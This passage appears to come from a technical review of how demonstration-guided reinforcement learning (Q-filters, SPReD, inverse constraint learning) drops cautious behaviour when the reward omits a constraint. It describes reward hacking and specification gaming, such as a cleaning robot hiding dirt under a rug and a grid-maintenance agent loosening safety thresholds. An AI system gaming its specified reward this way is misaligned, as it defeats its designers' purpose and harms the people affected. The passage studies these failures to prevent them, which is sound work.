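On the hospital detour, another action scores higher than the demonstrated one at only two of the eight steps, the junction and the side door. A designer could therefore measure 75 per cent agreement between the trained policy and the demonstration even though the robot never goes round the ward.

Real demonstrators make mistakes, and some overrides remove them. But a better demonstrator makes fewer mistakes, so a larger share of the overrides will remove precautions. Rejecting flawed recordings by hand before training also raises that share.

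### Value gates in recent methods

Researchers still use the Q-filter and rules like it. In *APC-RL*, Rietz, Zuidberg dos Martires and Stork (2026) included it as a baseline in a study of "misaligned" demonstrations, meaning ones that are in some way suboptimal for the learner's task. In one experiment they gave a learner demonstrations of how to reach one goal in a maze and rewarded it for reaching another. With an unfiltered cloning loss, the learner succeeded 7 per cent of the time. The Q-filter prevented that collapse, though learning was slower than with their own method. The filter suits this problem because the learner should discard a route to the wrong goal.

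Rietz and colleagues' other test used a car-racing game. The reward function gives points for covering the track and deducts a little for every step. They recorded ten runs by a human driver, who averaged about 250 points. The learner with the Q-filter reached about 900, the best score anyone could expect, after roughly 100,000 steps. A learner without demonstrations needed about 250,000 steps, and their own method needed about 30,000. Their method switches between a policy built on the demonstrations and one that ignores them, and the higher a policy's estimated value, the more often it gets control.

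The human was probably not very good at the game, but a driver who scored 250 because they braked gently for a passenger would have had the same influence on the final policy. In their discussion of limitations, Rietz and colleagues consider rewards that are too uninformative to expose bad demonstrations, but not rewards that undervalue good ones.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, applied a Q-filter to the critic. Their simulated car is stuck behind one slow vehicle and beside another, and must drop back before it can get around them. A hand-written controller supplied 200 demonstration episodes. The filtered loss trains the critic to score the demonstrated action at least 1 point above every alternative. The filter applies this loss only where the demonstrated action already scores highest, so the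 loss can only widen an existing lead.

In the experiment, a plain bonus of 2 points for every demonstrated action gave better results than the value filter on success, reward, speed and distance. This may be partly because a bonus can lift a demonstrated action above one that the critic would otherwise score higher. The experiment doesn't test a missing constraint, because the reward function already deducts 10 points for a crash.

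*MARL-GPT* (2026), which presents a model for tasks with many agents, describes a similar rule. One version of the training reinforces an action only if its estimated advantage is positive, meaning that the action is estimated to be worth more than what the policy would do on average. This version performed about as well as the standard one, and its learning rate was easier to choose.

Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, use values to choose which action the robot carries out. Their method, Q2RL, starts with a cloned policy and trains a second policy by reinforcement learning. At each step both policies propose an action, and the robot executes the cloned one if

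$$Q_{BC}(s, a_{BC}) > Q_{RL}(s, a_{RL}).$$

$Q_{BC}$ is the value of taking the cloned action and then continuing with the clone. To estimate it, Dodeja and colleagues run the clone for a few dozen episodes or more and record the return from each state, which gives an average value $V_{BC}(s)$. They then assume that people choose actions with a probability that rises exponentially with value, so that

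$$Q_{BC}(s,a) = V_{BC}(s) + \log \pi_{BC}(a \mid s) + H(s),$$

where $H(s)$ is the entropy of the clone's choice in that state. The more probable an action is under the clone, the higher its estimated value. They freeze this estimate, and only $Q_{RL}$ changes as training continues.

Q2RL avoids the problem with the side door. When the reward function includes the penalty, the clone's turn into the corridor scores 2 from the start, because the estimate is calculated as if the clone will finish the detour. This beats the ward route's −4, so the robot takes the detour. Without the penalty, the turn still scores 2 but the ward route scores 6, so the robot goes through the ward. $V_{BC}$ is based on returns under the specified reward, which also gives the clone no credit for avoiding the ward.

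The reward function that Dodeja and colleagues used on a real robot arm is almost the same as the hospital robot's. It gives 10 points for success and deducts 1 per step, with slight discounting. Within about two and a half hours of training, their method raised success from 70 to 100 per cent at inserting a peg, from 20 to 75 per cent at assembling a pipe, and from 35 to 70 per cent at packing parts into a tray. Each figure is based on 20 trials.

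They also report that with an earlier method, Imitation Bootstrapped RL, the robot twice pressed so hard against the board while learning to insert the peg that it shut down with a fault. This never happened with Q2RL. Imitation Bootstrapped RL makes the same kind of choice but uses a single critic that starts from random values. The reward function had no term for force, but the faults are weak evidence about missing constraints because the critic may have overrated some bad actions.

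Dodeja and colleagues credit Q2RL's smoother behaviour partly to its gate and better starting values, and partly to an extra cloning loss on the second policy. They say this loss sometimes prevents a perfect success rate, but they consider it crucial for safe, smooth movement on real hardware. Some of the caution therefore came from imitation with a fixed weight, even though the method is built around comparing values.

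### Evidence from neighbouring experiments

No published experiment appears to have tested a Q-filter on careful demonstrations with a constraint deliberately left out of the reward function, so the claim that the filter discards caution rests on the derivation above. It would be easy to test this directly by training the same learner on the same demonstrations with and without the filter, under a complete and an incomplete reward function, and counting the constraint violations in each case.

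*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) studies the relevant setting, in which the learner has safe demonstrations and a visible reward but no access to the costs. Its algorithm scores actions on a mixture of expected reward and estimated safety, and the experiments compare it with other algorithms that infer constraints. They therefore don't isolate the effect of filtering by reward alone.

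Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, tested a cruder reward filter on recordings of simulated robots. In each of 15 tasks, the robot had to either run without breaking a speed limit or steer round hazards. The recordings mix safe and unsafe behaviour, and a policy counts as safe if its average cost stays within a budget of 20 or 25. Cloning the highest-return recordings produced an unsafe policy on all 15 tasks. Cloning only recordings that had kept within the budget produced a safe policy on 12, so most tasks had safe behaviour to copy that ranking by return failed to select. But cloning a random selection of the same size produced an unsafe policy on 14 tasks, so these results could hardly show that ranking by return made matters worse.

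In a further experiment, they selected recordings with a learned safety score and then kept only the half with the higher returns. The policy stayed within its cost budget on the four tasks where a statistical test had certified that no more than a quarter of the selected recordings were unsafe. On the Hopper task, where the selection contained too many unsafe recordings to pass the test, keeping only the higher-return half raised the average cost to 82, against a budget of 20.

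This suggests that a reward filter does little harm when nearly all the options it chooses from are safe. Safe demonstrations don't guarantee that condition for a Q-filter, because it compares each demonstrated action with the learner's own, which may be unsafe.

Haroon and Fleming also found a problem with choosing step by step. They weighted individual steps by safety, using the benchmark's true costs, but on two of the running tasks the resulting policies still reached costs of 235 and 169 against a budget of 20. They argue that safety depends on manoeuvres lasting many steps, which this kind of weighting breaks up. On one navigation task, however, several versions of the weighting did stay within the budget. A Q-filter also works step by step, so it could break up a detour in the same way.

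The clearest case of reward training abandoning something the demonstrators did comes from a simulated door in the experiments of Dodeja and colleagues. WSRL, a method that pretrains on recorded data and then trains on the reward, opened the door on every trial after 300,000 steps, while Q2RL opened it on 87 per cent. But videos showed that the WSRL policy exploited the simulator with movements that would not work on a real door, while the Q2RL policy took hold of the handle first. The WSRL policy did better on the specified reward by dropping a step that the demonstrators had included. WSRL has no Q-filter, but if a learner with one found the same exploit, it would stop cloning the grasp as soon as the critic scored the exploit higher.

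## Why a more accurate critic repeats the mistake

By the end of training, the critic in the hospital example correctly values the ward route at 6 and the detour at 2 under the specified reward, so better estimates would not change what the filter does. A designer who sees the robot abandon the detour might still suspect the critic, since critics are often wrong, and collect more training data, which cannot help.

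### Two kinds of error

Let $\hat{Q}$ be the critic's estimate for an action, $Q_R$ the action's true value under the specified reward, and $Q_I$ its true value under the intended objective, with the robot behaving the same way afterwards in each case. Then

$$\hat{Q} - Q_I = (\hat{Q} - Q_R) + (Q_R - Q_I).$$

The first bracket is the *estimation error* and the second is the *specification error*. The ward route has a specification error of 6 − (−4) = 10, and the detour has none.

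Suppose the robot has made only a few trips through the ward, and the critic scores that route at 1 because it is wrong about the travel time. The estimation error is −5 and the total error is 5. The detour scores 2, so the filter keeps cloning it, but the patients are spared only because of the estimation error. After more trips, the ward route's score rises to 6. The estimation error is now zero, but the total error has doubled to 10, and the filter drops the detour.

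More data cannot reduce the specification error, because every recorded trip through the ward earns the same specified reward. Even a million trips would only confirm the value of 6. A larger network might represent where each patient is standing, but it would learn to ignore patients who didn't slow the robot down.

Ensembles, which train several critics and combine their estimates, don't help either. If ten critics have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.95. But all ten train on the same reward function, so they all overvalue the ward route by 10, and averaging does not reduce that error. The shared error also creates no disagreement between the critics' estimates, so a designer who watches for disagreement gets no warning.

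Learned rewards for language models have the same limit. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, combined several reward models, which are networks trained to predict what people prefer. The ensembles did better than single models, especially when their members were pretrained separately, but language models still produced outputs that every member overrated. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains mathematically that disagreement between judges carries information about their individual errors but not about an error they all share.

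In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several models graded a language model's answers to school mathematics problems. Late in training, the combined grade kept rising while true accuracy fell, as had happened with a single grader. Those graders could at least have different standards for a good answer, whereas critics trained on one hand-written reward function all learn the same standard.

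### Weighting a demonstration by confidence

The Q-filter ignores how uncertain the critic is, so a difference in scores that is only noise can switch off the cloning loss. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, replaced the yes-or-no decision with a weight between 0 and 1. Their method, SPReD, trains ten critics and treats their scores for each action as samples from a normal distribution. One version, SPReD-P, multiplies the cloning loss by the probability that the demonstrated action is better,

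$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\hat{Q}_d - \hat{Q}_\pi}{\sqrt{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_\pi^2}}\right),$$

where $\hat{Q}_d$ and $\hat{Q}_\pi$ are the average scores of the demonstrated action and the learner's own, $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_\pi$ are the standard deviations of those scores, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The table applies this formula to the hospital junction. The middle column uses the reward function that omits the patients, so the detour gets 2 and the ward route gets 6. The right-hand column adds the missing penalty of 10, which lowers the ward route to −4.

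| Standard deviation of each score | Weight on the detour, patients omitted | Weight on the detour, patients included |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 66% |
| 3 | 17% | 92% |
| 1 | 0.2% | over 99.99% |
| 0.5 | below one in a hundred million | practically 100% |

With a standard deviation of 3, SPReD-P still clones the detour at 17 per cent strength, whereas a Q-filter using the average scores would not clone it at all. But the 17 per cent reflects uncertainty about travel times, which further training removes. Zhu and colleagues prove that the weight on a demonstrated action tends to zero if the action is worth less than the best alternative and the critics converge on the true values. They present this as an advantage because the learner can stop imitating poor demonstrations without a schedule for reducing the weight.

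Zhu and colleagues recommend their other version, SPReD-E, for most applications. It uses the weight $e^{A/\beta} - 1$, clipped between 0 and 1, where $A$ is the demonstrated action's lead in average score and $\beta$ grows with the spread of the scores. At the junction $A$ is −4, so the weight is 0 however widely the scores are spread.

A more accurate critic helps in the right-hand column, where the reward function is complete. Any override of the detour there comes from estimation error, so reducing that error prevents the override.

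SPReD's experiments fit this account. They covered eight simulated tasks for a robot arm or hand, with a reward only for success. Using ten critics in an otherwise ordinary Q-filter raised the success rate on seven tasks, for instance from 76 to 86 per cent at turning a block in the hand. On stacking two blocks, where every demonstration succeeded, the ordinary Q-filter reached 5 per cent, the ten-critic filter 14 per cent and SPReD-E 92 per cent, so most of the gain on that task came from SPReD-E's weighting.

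Critic error can also make a filter copy bad actions. When Zhu and colleagues mixed one expert demonstration with 99 random ones on a pick-and-place task, the plain Q-filter did worse than a learner with no demonstrations, while SPReD still performed well. They didn't count how often the filters wrongly overrode good demonstrated actions, and extra critics also improve other parts of training, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from keeping those actions.

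### What stronger learners did with flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable learners do better or worse on an intended objective when they train on a flawed reward function, or proxy, instead. They wrote nine proxies of three types for four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for diabetes, and the video game Riverraid.

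| Type of flaw | Meaning | Proxies tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The right considerations, in the wrong proportions | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological | A different measure stands in for the intended one | 4 | 3 |
| Scope | The right measure, over too small an area or time | 1 | 1 |

They then trained networks of different sizes, with the largest between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest, depending on the simulation. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward. On five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward, and on four of those five the drop came suddenly at a particular size.

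In one traffic simulation, the designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged the controlled car onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed because most of the cars were already on the motorway, but the people on the slip road never got to work.

The COVID proxy is closer to a missing constraint. It counted infections and the severity of restrictions but left out political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions early, before many people were visibly ill, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. It did better on everything the proxy measured, but Pan and colleagues expected the public to resent the early restrictions. In a separate experiment, they gave the learner more accurate information by increasing the rate of random testing. The proxy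 reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly.

Pan and colleagues always enlarged the actor and critic together, so these experiments don't isolate the critic's effect. The learners also had no demonstrations. Flawed rewards were often harmless. When the Riverraid proxy rewarded survival and penalised shooting, larger networks flew better and scored more points in the real game. The harmful cases were hard to anticipate, though, because the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the simulations. A designer comparing the two on early policies would have found that they broadly agreed.

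Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a simulation in which the specification error can be counted exactly. A cleaning robot moves around a five-by-five grid that contains four pieces of dirt and a bin. A sensor gives a point for every floor cell that doesn't look dirty, whether the robot has vacuumed up the dirt or put a rug over it. The true reward counts only dirt delivered to the bin. The robot can carry only one piece at a time, so it has to go to the bin after vacuuming up each piece, but it can cover a piece in a single action.

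Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt, scored the maximum of 24 on the sensor and delivered nothing. The other actually cleaned, scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 pieces on average. A perfect critic for the sensor's reward would assign the two policies almost the same value, and with discounting it would assign the faster one a higher value. A network trained on the sensor's reward ended with a score of 23 and no deliveries.

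Osei then defined a cost of one unit for each piece the robot covers, plus one if it is still holding a piece when time runs out. The robot must have delivered, covered or kept every piece that no longer shows, so in any episode

$$\text{gain in sensor score} = \text{true reward} + \text{cost}.$$

The cost therefore equals the specification error in the episode's total reward. Osei subtracted 2 points per unit of cost during training, so hiding a piece lost a point overall. The resulting policy hid no pieces and delivered two of the four, with the same sensor score of 23.

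Its cost was still 1, which means it finished holding a piece, although Osei describes the policy as free of abandoned dirt. The baseline's figures are also slightly inconsistent. The sensor starts at 20, so a final score of 23 is a gain of 3, but Osei reports 2.

The penalty may not account for all of the improvement. The penalised learner trained for 800 episodes, compared with the baseline's 500, and half of each training batch came from 20 episodes of honest demonstrations. In an earlier version, newer data overwrote the demonstrations during training, and the true reward fell back towards the baseline's. All of this training used one layout. Osei also knew both ways of cheating when writing the cost, knowledge that a designer who has overlooked a constraint doesn't have.

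### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, analyse an agent with no estimation error. It knows exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They ask how much information about the true reward the designer must put into the proxy for the result to be safe.

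They call a reward function consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, regardless of the actions that led to them. To define catastrophe they use two reference points. One is the value of a policy chosen without any information, such as a robot with random control signals, which falls over and does little harm. The other is the value of optimising a reward function unrelated to the true one, which they expect to be far worse, because a capable agent would rearrange the world to suit it. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ set between the two. Their main theorem states that a safe proxy must carry at least

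$$\frac{1}{p}\; d_{KL}\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(q)\right)$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here $p$ is the best chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one chosen outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The number $q$ is slightly above the value of optimising an unrelated reward, and $d_{KL}$ measures how different two coins are when they land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $q$. The factor $1/p$ arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be achievable, and so has to identify many safe ones as alternatives.

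Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. A human engineer would know to leave them alone. The designer can penalize this once someone has thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such failures to list in advance.

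The bound depends on numbers that nobody has measured. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $q = 0.01$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, it is about 2.3 million bits, small enough to fit in a 300-kilobyte file. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitively large bound by supposing that a single outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. In practice, a single penalty for endangering patients would cover every ward in the hospital. A second theorem allows for groups of outcomes with the same value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound can stay just as large. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

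They contrast consequentialist objectives with ones that judge actions directly, as imitation does. A learner with a cloning loss has both kinds, and the Q-filter uses the consequentialist one to determine when the other applies. Their theorems don't cover this combination, but they prove that an agent held close enough to a harmless starting policy can outperform that policy using a proxy that carries very little information. The proof shows that a suitable proxy and degree of restraint exist, but doesn't give a way to find them. Quantilizers similarly limit optimisation by choosing at random among the better actions of a trusted policy.

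### What pessimism about value covers

A common way to make a learner cautious is to score each action by the lowest estimate in an ensemble of critics. This lowers the score of actions for which the critics' estimates differ, typically the ones with little data. The ward route would score badly at first, but after enough trips every critic's estimate, including the lowest, would be about 6.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose a broader kind of pessimism that covers some missing constraints. Their agent treats its reward function as uncertain. It assigns probabilities to a large set of world-models that each predict observations and rewards, and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects the most probable models until their total probability reaches $\beta$, say 95 per cent. It then finds the policy with the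 highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

The agent also has a mentor, such as a person, who can choose an action for it. To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. The mentor acts if that amount exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor's and that the probability of asking falls to zero.

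Their safety guarantee concerns any event $E$ that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world-model $\mu$. The factor $c_E$ compares this with the prior probability of a second model, $\mu_E$, which matches the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, both models fit the data equally well, so the evidence can't rule out $\mu_E$. If $\beta$ is high enough to include it, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. If $c_E\, w(\mu)$ is 0.001, a 99 per cent guarantee requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.99999.

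The designer doesn't need to describe $E$, and the real reward doesn't need to reflect it. If no robot has ever entered the ward, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would take the detour even though the reward function has no term for patients. Cohen and Hutter prove as a corollary that the agent will probably never take an action the mentor would never take. An ensemble of critics doesn't provide this protection because none of its members includes the possibility that entering the ward ends all reward.

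The protection lasts only until the event happens. Cohen and Hutter assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent's actual rewards always exceed some small positive number. Suppose the mentor drives through the ward once in an emergency. The next reward is positive, which contradicts $\mu_E$, so Bayes' rule eliminates that model. If the trip frightened a patient, the reward didn't show it, so nothing the agent observed counts against going that way again. The protection still covers more specific events that haven't happened, such as entering the ward during visiting hours, but it requires a higher $\beta$ for them if the agent gives complicated models a lower prior probability.

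The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the agent chooses the considerate option as often as its mentor does. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who flips a fair coin at every step, earning a reward of 1 for heads and a half for tails. They prove that in the long run the agent picks heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. They regard this as an improvement, which it is if reward is all that matters. But if tails were the considerate choice, the agent would make that choice less often than its mentor.

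Cohen and Hutter's agent is an idealisation, since its calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that doesn't use Bayesian inference. It copies what the mentor did in similar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. It never observes a payoff, so the guarantee holds for every payoff function under which an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. The guarantee therefore covers unwritten limits that the mentor respects.

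Plaut, Zhu and Russell's guarantee requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known, learnable class. They prove that in general, an agent must either keep asking for help or face near-certain catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows that a similar approach also achieves high total reward when mistakes can be permanent. Both results measure the agent's performance against the mentor's, so neither guarantees that the agent will do better than its demonstrator, which the Q-filter was designed to allow.

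## Inferring the missing constraint from the reward the demonstrator gave up

Once the critic has learned that the ward route is worth 6 and the detour 2, the Q-filter treats the detour as a mistake. A designer who trusts the demonstrator could instead conclude from the same two numbers that the detour is deliberate, since a competent driver who gives up 4 points on every trip probably has a reason, and that reason probably has to do with the ward.

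Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two bridges. The agent earns more the sooner it reaches its goal, and the lower bridge is the shorter way. In the real world there is a lion on that bridge, but the simulator used for training leaves it out. A learner that maximises its reward in the simulator will take the lower bridge, and in the real world the lion will eat it. The demonstrator knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge. A learner that noticed how much reward the demonstrator gave up could conclude that the lower bridge is off limits without knowing why.

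Researchers call this inverse constraint learning. It takes the designer's reward for the task as given and infers only the missing limits, whereas inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a whole reward function from behaviour. The result is a separate constraint that a designer can inspect or apply to another task. Papadopoulos and Vouros's SafeQIL algorithm instead builds estimated safety into its scores for actions.

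### How much one detour proves

The inference needs a model of how demonstrators choose. In the one that Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adopt, the demonstrator picks at random among the permitted routes but favours those with a high reward. If $C$ is the set of constraints, a permitted route $\xi$ has probability

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi' \text{ permitted by } C} e^{\beta R(\xi')},$$

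and a forbidden route has probability zero. $R(\xi)$ is the route's total specified reward. The number $\beta$ describes how reliably the demonstrator finds the best route. At $\beta = 0$ every permitted route is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the demonstrator almost always takes the best one.

Suppose the hospital has only the two routes, and $\beta = 1$. With no constraint, the demonstrator takes the detour with probability $e^2/(e^2 + e^6)$, or 0.018. If the ward is off limits, the probability is 1. One detour is therefore about 56 times as likely under the constraint as without it. Five independent detours are $56^5$ times as likely, which is about $5 \times 10^8$. A designer who initially gave such a constraint a one in a thousand chance would now be almost certain of it.

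The strength of the evidence depends on how much reward the demonstrator gives up.

| Reward given up per trip | Likelihood ratio, one detour | Likelihood ratio, five detours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.7 | about 700 |
| 2 | 8.4 | about 42,000 |
| 4 | 56 | about 500 million |

The top row isn't 1 because a driver banned from the ward would always take the detour, while an indifferent driver would take it only half the time. Precautions for which the demonstrator gave up little reward are the weakest evidence of a missing constraint. For a given missing penalty, they are also the precautions that a Q-filter is most likely to be wrong about if it drops them.

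The figures also depend on $\beta$, which nobody observes. With $\beta = 0.1$, a demonstrator with no constraint would take the detour 40 per cent of the time, and five detours would favour the constraint by a factor of only about 96. The calculation also treats the trips as independent, but five trips by one driver who always goes that way out of habit are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Finally, the model assumes that the driver knew about the ward route and judged its length correctly, so it leaves out demonstrators who were mistaken about either.

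A detour also gives little information about how bad the forbidden thing is. Suppose the ward is not banned but carries an unwritten penalty, which the demonstrator subtracts from the value of the ward route. With a penalty of 4 the demonstrator would take the detour half the time, with a penalty of 7 about 95 per cent of the time, and with a penalty of 10 about 99.8 per cent. A penalty of 10 would therefore produce almost the same recordings as an absolute ban. The recordings do show that the penalty probably exceeds the 4 points given up, which is enough to decide that an override at this junction would be wrong, but not to predict what the demonstrator would do on an urgent delivery where the ward route saved 20.

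### Searching for the most likely constraint

In the example, someone had already thought of the ward, but a learner has to search through many possible constraints. Scobee and Sastry point out that the rewards of the demonstrated routes don't depend on $C$, so the constraints affect the likelihood of the recordings only through $Z(C)$. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability from other routes without forbidding any that a demonstrator took.

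Taken literally, this rule forbids everything that isn't in the recordings. Suppose the hospital also has a second corridor that is safe but takes 10 steps, so its value is 0. Banning the ward raises the probability of the demonstrated detour from 0.018 to 0.88. Banning the second corridor too raises it to 1, so the rule bans that corridor as well, even though the demonstrator ignored it only because it was slow.

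Scobee and Sastry discuss several ways to stop this. A designer can restrict the search to a library of plausible constraints or penalise large sets. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does the latter by including a term for the number of constraints in its problem statement. Scobee and Sastry build the set greedily, starting with no constraints. In each round, their algorithm computes how often an unconstrained agent would meet each state, action or feature, then bans the one that removes the most remaining probability without conflicting with a demonstration. They prove that the greedy set removes at least 63 per cent as much probability as the best set of the same size.

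The algorithm stops when another ban would barely improve the fit, which Scobee and Sastry measure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded routes and the predicted ones. In the hospital, banning the ward lowers the divergence from 4.0 to 0.13, and banning the second corridor lowers it by the remaining 0.13. That is just over their chosen threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm would ban the harmless corridor. If that corridor were one step longer, the improvement would be 0.05 and the algorithm would not ban it. The threshold limits false constraints, but the algorithm can still ban a safe route that is almost as good as the demonstrated one.

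They tried the method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking across a room with an obstacle on the floor. As a baseline, they first learned a reward from people crossing the same room when it was empty. The algorithm then detected an obstacle in the middle of the room. It left some of the obstacle's squares unmarked because the squares it did mark already made paths through the rest unlikely. It also marked three squares where there was nothing. In a simulated grid, it missed a forbidden diagonal move because the move led away from the goal, so no agent would have made it anyway.

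A missed constraint of that kind does no harm while the reward stays the same. A more serious weakness is that the algorithm can only infer constraints that every demonstration obeys. If the demonstrator drives through the ward once in an emergency, the algorithm can no longer ban the ward. Scobee and Sastry name tolerance for occasional violations as future work.

### Training a network to recognise what is permitted

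Scobee and Sastry's search needs a finite list of states and a complete model of the environment. Anwar and colleagues replaced it with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$ that rates each action in each state from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (permitted). A route's rating is the product of the ratings of its steps, so one forbidden step rules out the whole route.

Training alternates between two stages. In the first, a policy learns to maximise the specified reward while keeping its expected cost, $1 - \zeta_\theta$, below a very small limit. This is the constrained problem with a price $\lambda$ on cost, except that the cost comes from the network and not from the designer. The policy also gets a bonus for randomness, so that it matches the model of demonstrators above. In the second stage, the network's parameters move in the direction that increases

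$$\underset{\text{demonstrated routes}}{\text{average}} \log \zeta_\theta(\xi) \;-\; \underset{\text{policy routes}}{\text{average}} \log \zeta_\theta(\xi),$$

where the policy routes are the ones that the policy has just taken. The first term raises the permission of what the demonstrator did, and the second lowers the permission of what the policy did. A further term pulls all outputs towards 1, so that the network forbids no more than it needs to.

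At the start the network permits nearly everything, so the hospital robot drives through the ward. Training then lowers the ward's permission, because the ward appears in the robot's routes but in none of the demonstrator's. In the next round the robot takes the best route still permitted, which is the detour. Its routes now match the demonstrator's, so the two terms cancel and the network stops changing.

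With the Q-filter, the robot would have stopped imitating once it discovered the ward route. Here that discovery becomes an example of what to forbid, so more accurate values help. A policy that optimises the specified reward well finds high-reward shortcuts quickly, and the network can only learn to forbid shortcuts that the policy has found. However, the policy has to take a shortcut before it can learn not to, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a ward.

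Anwar and colleagues tested this on reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well while defeating the designer's purpose. An agent on a rectangular track earns 3 points whenever it drives onto a tile marked with a dollar. The designer wants it to go round clockwise, but an agent that learns from the reward alone steps back and forth on one dollar tile and earns more than the demonstrator does. With the learned constraint, the agent matched the demonstrator's performance, as intended. An adaptation of the imitation method GAIL that adds the log of the network's permission value to the reward did so too. A plain classifier, trained to tell demonstrated routes from those of the unconstrained agent, did much worse.

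The two better methods differed when the task changed. Anwar and colleagues took a constraint learned from a simulated four-legged robot that had to stay out of an area behind its starting point. They applied it to a different robot with a different reward and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. With their constraint, both new robots performed as well as a demonstrator. With the constraints from the other two methods, the robots never entered the forbidden area but earned less reward than robots that ignored it, because those constraints ruled out too much else.

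The network evaluates each step separately, so it cannot represent a limit that depends on earlier steps, such as the one Fang and colleagues found in doctors' vasopressor doses. The method also treats every constraint as absolute, and its model of demonstrators is exact only in deterministic environments.

### A game over many tasks

In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) argue that a learner should look for constraints that hold across tasks. Their example is a friend who is asked to make toast, and later to wash the dishes, and who avoids breaking plates both times.

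They start from a single task and describe it as a game between two players. The policy player wants as much specified reward as possible. The constraint player picks a constraint from a set of candidates, and it wins by finding one that the policy breaks more than the demonstrator does. Write $J(\pi, f)$ for the expected total of $f$ when following policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ for the demonstrator's policy. The game then solves

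$$\max_\pi J(\pi, r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, c) \le J(\pi_E, c) \ \text{ for every candidate } c.$$

The policy has to be at least as safe as the demonstrator by every candidate measure, because the learner doesn't know which measure is correct. The algorithm alternates between training a policy under the current constraint and choosing a new constraint based on all the policies so far.

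Their safety theorem says that at least one constraint found along the way produces a policy with

$$J(\pi, c^*) - J(\pi_E, c^*) \le \bar\epsilon\, T \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi, r) \ge J(\pi_E, r).$$

Here $c^*$ is the true constraint, $T$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $\bar\epsilon$ measures how much better the constraint player could have done with the best single choice in hindsight. As the number of rounds grows, $\bar\epsilon$ goes to zero, and in that limit the learner is as safe as the demonstrator and earns at least as much reward.

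The reward half holds because the algorithm sets the cost limit at the demonstrator's own cost, so the demonstrator's policy always qualifies, and the learner takes the best policy that does. The safety half holds because, if the learner's policies kept breaking $c^*$ more than the demonstrator did, $c^*$ would have been a strong choice for the constraint player, and failing to choose it would make $\bar\epsilon$ large. This argument requires $c^*$ to be among the candidates, so the method does not protect patients if its network cannot detect them. Kim and colleagues also do not account for errors from having too few recordings.

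The theorem does not require an optimal demonstrator. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the demonstrator's actions on two simulated walking tasks, the learner got more reward than the demonstrator and was just as safe.

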